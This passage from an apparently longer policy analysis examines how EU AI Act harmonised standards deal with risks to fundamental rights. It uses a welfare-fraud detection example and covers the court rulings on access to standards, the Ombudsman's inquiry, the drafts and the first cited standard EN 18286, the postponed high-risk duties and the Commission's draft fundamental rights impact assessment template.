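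Suppose a second case handler can review every flag in the earlier example for €30 each, and this clears half of the honest people and none of the fraudulent ones. In Group A the agency would pay €6,000 to spare 20 people a wrongful delay, or €300 per person. That is surely not grossly disproportionate to three weeks without income, so the rule gives a clear answer without an exact scale of harm. In Group B the agency would pay €3,000 to spare 10 people, which is also €300 per person. Under the rule, the agency should therefore add the review for both groups. After the review, 2.5% of honest claimants in Group A and 1.1% in Group B would still face a wrongful flag. Half as many honest people would be delayed, but the risk in Group A would still be more than twice the risk in Group B. A test based on the cost of preventing each harm does not measure how unequally the harms are distributed,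 which is the main concern of discrimination law.

### Methods for grading impacts on rights

Others have tried to build the missing scales. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) sets out a two-step method, using a tool that predicts reoffending as its example. First, the assessor grades likelihood by comparing the factors that increase the risk with the measures that counter it, and grades severity by the intensity of the hazard, the sensitivity of what is at stake and the vulnerability of those exposed. The assessor then applies a balancing test, which is closer to what a court does. The advantage of separating the steps is that a low score does not automatically make an interference with a right acceptable.

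Mantelero also thinks that assessors can grade impacts on rights, but finds serious faults in existing models. Some are long questionnaires that raise awareness without measuring much. Others add up variables that use different scales, or merge all rights into one total, so that small effects on many rights could hide a grave effect on one. Mantelero prefers a short list of common variables, independent expert evaluation and participation by the people affected. Mantelero would have supervisory authorities set the method, as data protection authorities did for impact assessments under the EU's data protection law, and standards bodies keep to safety and security. Mantelero agrees with Gornet and Maxwell that standards bodies should not make these judgments, but is more optimistic that someone can make them systematically before an AI system is in use.

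Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, likewise see no basic conflict between protecting rights and quantifying risk. They argue that the Act implies putting severity first, so presumably a grave harm would not be ignored merely because it is unlikely. But they call the choice of method political, and even probability is ambiguous. When a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, listeners may not know which event the figure describes. In the fraud example, an honest person in Group A has a 5% chance of being flagged, while a flagged person has a 20% chance of being honest. Both figures describe the same 40 mistakes, but a provider that reports only the first makes the system look four times safer than one that reports the second.

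These methods counter the claim that risks to rights cannot be graded. They are most useful for ranking risks and identifying extreme cases, but they do not establish how much risk is acceptable.

### Who decides if the standard does not?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, describe three ways for standards bodies to handle what they call hard normative questions. The bodies could answer the questions themselves, though they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could look for a consensus in existing laws and treaties and write it into the standard. Or they could require providers to disclose enough information for others to decide.

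Laux and colleagues expected the standards bodies to seek consensus, because ISO had generally done so. ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility, was first planned as something auditors could certify. An advisory group objected that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, which were for governments to define, and the standard became guidance without requirements. Even when the drafters borrowed from international law, they disagreed about whether its precautionary principle takes account of cost. A later ISO report on bias in AI describes various fairness measures but leaves fairness undefined.

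Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a vague standard gets the presumption of conformity and sets its own thresholds, with no outside involvement. Laux and colleagues think this is as illegitimate as letting the standards body set them. They add that the blame may fall on people who had no say in the system's design, such as a case handler who acts on its flag. Gornet and Maxwell argue that regulators and judges should decide, but that helps only after the system is on sale, and a judge will usually become involved only if a claimant finds out what happened and sues. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers or deployers who control how risk is measured arrange the numbers to suit themselves. They are mainly concerned about companies escaping the high-risk category, but a provider has the same incentive when it judges its own residual risk.

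Laux and colleagues propose ethical disclosure by default as a remedy. Standards would set a minimum of tests and documents, including several fairness measures, descriptions of the training data, and records of the provider's ethical choices. Agencies that use the system, people affected by it, civil society groups, courts and regulators could ask for the results. Gornet and Maxwell support the idea. It also fits European equality law, which judges mostly apply case by case without fixed thresholds.

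Disclosure would make some of the provider's choices harder to hide. An agency that learned that the system wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 2.2% in another could refuse to buy it or pay for the second review. If it learned only that flags are 80% reliable in both groups, it would have no reason to do either. But the provider would still have to judge the residual risk acceptable under Article 9 before anyone else sees the product. The agency is not a neutral judge either, since it wants to catch fraud, and it may lack staff who can interpret the tests. The committee would also still have to choose which measures to require, although requiring several involves a much smaller value judgment than picking one and setting a limit.

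## 2024–2026: a court ruling, a delayed law and the first standards

A claimant who obtained the fraud system's test results would also need the standard used for the testing, to see which tests it required and which it left out. In 2021 she would usually have had to buy the standard. The Court of Justice changed this in 2024, in a case about toys and chemicals.

### Public.Resource.Org and the right to read a standard

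In 2018, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that support the Toy Safety Directive and REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They relied on the EU's law on access to documents. That law requires an institution to withhold a document if releasing it would harm commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused the request because the standards bodies claimed copyright in the texts and it saw no overriding public interest in releasing them. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the refusal.

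On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. According to IPPT's case summary *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the Court reasoned that the four standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, as it had already said of harmonised standards in *James Elliott*. The rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance therefore create an overriding interest in letting people read them.

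The organisations had also argued that harmonised standards should have no copyright at all, and the Advocate General had agreed. The Court accepted the organisations' public-interest argument and so did not examine the copyright argument. The standards bodies welcomed this the same day in CEN-CENELEC's statement *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024).

The case concerned one refusal to release four documents, so the Court did not order the Commission to publish every harmonised standard. *Is it really all about the money?*, a commentary on the case, takes the ruling to mean that such standards must be free to read, and points out that the standards bodies fund their work by selling them. National standards bodies have since set up platforms to give people access. But when the Commission granted access to some ISO and IEC standards in September 2024, the two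 organisations asked the General Court to annul the decision, partly because they considered the March ruling limited in scope, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) returned to the subject on 21 April 2026, in a dispute over cigarette emissions. An EU directive limits these emissions and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking wanted the authorities to ensure that filter cigarettes met the limits. According to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, the Court held that individuals must have free and effective access to the measuring methods, and that the EU must bear the cost. The standards bodies noted in *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (CEN-CENELEC,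 2026) that the Court had again said nothing on whether copyright exists in standards.

These rulings largely vindicate Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2021 complaint that people had to pay to read the rules. They also make it harder to describe harmonised standards as purely private documents. But the Court did not consider who writes a standard or whether private bodies may make decisions about rights. Ebers's doubts about judicial review also remain, because a claimant who can read a bad threshold may still be unable to get a court to annul it.

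The right to read a standard also comes late. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that it must withhold these documents to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The claimant could comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but she could not find out which experts had argued for a looser test or who employed them.

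### Who writes the drafts

For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), Mélanie Gornet, Maxwell's co-author on the 2024 article, analysed 436 charters on AI ethics and interviewed JTC 21 experts about how they draft and negotiate. Experts from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can pay for it. Academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money, and many are frustrated. Technical specialists find the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confusing, and they are under pressure to deliver quickly.

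Interviews show how participants experience the work, but they cannot establish how often a company's wording prevailed. The finding about teams still matters because the number of experts may be a poor measure of influence. A company with four people can follow four drafts at once, while a single volunteer from a charity has to pick one. In an earlier working paper, *Regulation through standardisation*, Gornet (2024) argued that the Commission's tight schedule would probably strengthen industry's influence, and that the standards bodies lacked the competence to deal with fundamental rights.

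JTC 21 surveyed its own members and observers in spring 2025. Based on the results, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the common claim that big technology companies dominate the committee. But only 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and the sample may not be representative, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). If 75 of the 146 came from outside industry, and the 49 people who did not answer all worked for companies, the share from outside industry would fall from just over half to 38%. "Independents" is also a vague term that might include consultants with corporate clients.

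Civil society groups hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, takes an active part. The EU helps to fund this participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standardisation work, including AI. The claimant therefore has more people speaking for her than critics expected in 2021, but they still can't vote on the final text.

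### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Nobody outside the committee can check these claims properly. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers without consent. Even the Commission can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

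Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. Her office wrote in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as legal scholars had been saying since 2021.

The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting closely and bears final responsibility for quality control. But it also said it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the drafters follow the procedure and the content matches the law's essential requirements. A wide range of thresholds could match a word like "acceptable", and by the Commission's account the standards bodies choose among them.

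In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote that important issues remained, particularly transparency. She noted that the Court had not taken a position on whether there may also be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants, although the Commission had treated this point as settled in its earlier reply. She asked for a meeting to discuss the matter.

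In her decision of 25 November 2026, she nevertheless found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also made non-binding suggestions for more transparency, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

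Her finding on review weakens Ebers's argument that the Commission checks standards only formally. It leaves open the objection that private bodies should not make these choices, because the inquiry concerned how the Commission supervises the system, not whether legislators should have chosen it.

### What the drafts decide

Gornet found that the standards bodies were "playing it safe" by keeping their texts general. She warned that the AI trustworthiness framework, the standard on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, might largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found similar problems. One of their main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Gornet's thesis describes the drafts up to March 2025, and the committee has since revised the framework.

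The officials used a checklist for that review that CEN and CENELEC had agreed with the Commission, and they will use it again for the final assessment. Three of its criteria are hard to reconcile when a standard addresses a risk to a fundamental right: the standard should not interpret legal requirements, repeat them unsuitably or leave room for arbitrary choices.

Suppose the drafters want to set out how large a gap in wrongful fraud flags is acceptable. If they set a maximum of one percentage point, they are interpreting the word "acceptable". If they write that the gap must be acceptable, they are repeating the Act. If they tell each provider to choose its own limit, two providers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions, which looks arbitrary. That approach is easier to defend if the standard also specifies what evidence the provider must consider and whom it must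 consult, but the provider would still choose the number. The drafters' caution may therefore come from the rules of their task as well as from a lack of expertise or courage.

This choice has to appear in the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228. The working group finished its text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of the public enquiry. ETUC's newsletter describes the draft as covering risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. The draft also contains methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk", but the newsletter does not specify who decides what level is acceptable. A method for reaching an acceptable level does not define that level, so the provider will probably set the criteria, as manufacturers of medical devices do. This is an inference, and it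 is hard to confirm because unfinished standards are confidential. In October 2026 the standard was still in development.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, defines concepts and measures and sets requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and models. It covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, which could leave an important gap for the fraud system. For example, an agency might deliberately have the system treat short residence as a warning sign, and the system might then flag far more people born abroad. The agency intended to use the factor but perhaps not the result, so it is unclear whether the standard would apply. Anti-discrimination law may still forbid the result, because indirect discrimination does not require intent. The working group planned to send the draft to the Commission by June 2026.

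Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses. The Commission asked for standards that apply to every kind of high-risk system, so the same text has to suit exam marking, border control and sickness benefit. A standard for detecting welfare fraud alone could name the groups to compare and require providers to report the share of honest claimants flagged in each. It would be far more useful to an engineer, but it would also bring the committee closer to the decisions that Gornet and Maxwell had said it should not make, such as which measure of fairness suits a given use. The proposal works best if someone with public authority makes those decisions first.

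### The first cited standard

EN 18286:2026, the first standard the Commission cited, is a quality management standard that deals with how a company organises its work. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

National standards bodies had rejected an earlier draft in a public enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. The draft had the support of too few national members and too few votes weighted by population, and it drew 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the working group scheduled five days in London in March for disputed cases. The process can therefore stop a draft that lacks support, although the bodies that stopped this one are private or semi-private organisations rather than parliaments.

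The Commission had also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international management standard for AI, although adopting it would have saved a lot of time. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because its basic concept of risk differs from the Act's. ISO management standards usually define risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. A company could manage the risks to its objectives very well while thousands of honest claimants waited for their money. In rejecting the standard, the Commission made a substantive judgment about rights. It also avoided the outcome that worried Ebers, in which CEN and CENELEC take over an international text that European interest groups had little chance to influence.

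The new standard supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have a quality management system with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and accountability. The presumption of conformity should therefore cover that duty and leave the requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy to other standards. Article 17 mentions the risk management system that Article 9 requires, but only as one of the things the provider must organise.

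The company behind the fraud system could follow EN 18286 by recording who decides whether a gap between groups is acceptable, on what evidence and with whose approval. These records would help an authority reconstruct the decision. But a company could presumably comply whether it accepts a gap of three points or half a point. The provider of such a system assesses itself, so no outsider has to check before sale that it followed the procedure.

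The first standard is thus close to what critics were willing to leave to standards bodies, since even the stricter critics accepted standards on documentation and procedure. It is therefore weak evidence on whether a committee can decide how much risk to a fundamental right is acceptable.

### Late standards and the postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the standards, and then the extended deadline of August 2025. Late that year the Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether standards and other support tools were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Under that proposal, delays in writing the standards could have delayed the duties too.

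In 2026, legislators amended the Act to set fixed dates instead. According to the European Parliament, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as welfare and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For the fraud system, this is 16 months later than the original date of 2 August 2026. The amendment responded to slow progress in setting up national authorities as well as to late standards.

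The postponement weakens the defence of the system that standards are voluntary. If companies could readily comply by other means, the duties could have started on time. By citing the missing standards as a reason to wait, legislators came close to conceding Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2021 argument that providers depend on standards in practice. Waiting may still have been sensible, since small companies in particular would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and pay lawyers to defend their interpretation.

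A claimant whom the system wrongly flags in early 2027 can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection law, but because of the delay, the provider will not yet have any duty under Article 9 to assess or reduce the risk to her.

The Commission could have filled the gap with common specifications, as Pouget and Zuhdi had proposed, but in February 2026 it said it was not planning any. It preferred to issue guidance, and would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance can help a provider interpret the Act, but it does not carry a presumption of conformity. The Commission's stated reason was that standardisation draws on the state of the art and on consensus between industry and society. That is a good reason to let engineers choose test methods, but a poor one for letting them decide how many wrongful delays are tolerable, because knowing the state of the art does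 not answer that question.

### A questionnaire for deployers

The Commission has turned to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, for one part of the judgment. On 16 November 2026 it published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of the welfare agency. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. From 2 December 2027 agencies will have to send their results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

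The agency can answer some of the questions much better than the software company can. It knows how long a flagged claimant waits and how many case handlers are on duty, and it can find out whether people understand how to appeal. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights is optimistic about such assessments. According to ETUC's 2026 newsletter, the rights agency interviewed providers and deployers in fields including public benefits and employment, and its report presents a rights-based approach to AI as feasible.

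A public institution wrote the questions, which removes part of the objection to private rule-making. But under Article 27, the agency must only describe the people affected, the risks of harm, the human oversight and the measures it will take if something goes wrong. Unlike the provider under Article 9, it does not have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An agency could truthfully report that the system wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 2.2% in another, describe its complaints procedure, and start using the system.

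The agency also relies on the provider for those figures. The questionnaire can bring out local facts that no European standard could cover in advance, but its value depends partly on which tests the committee requires.
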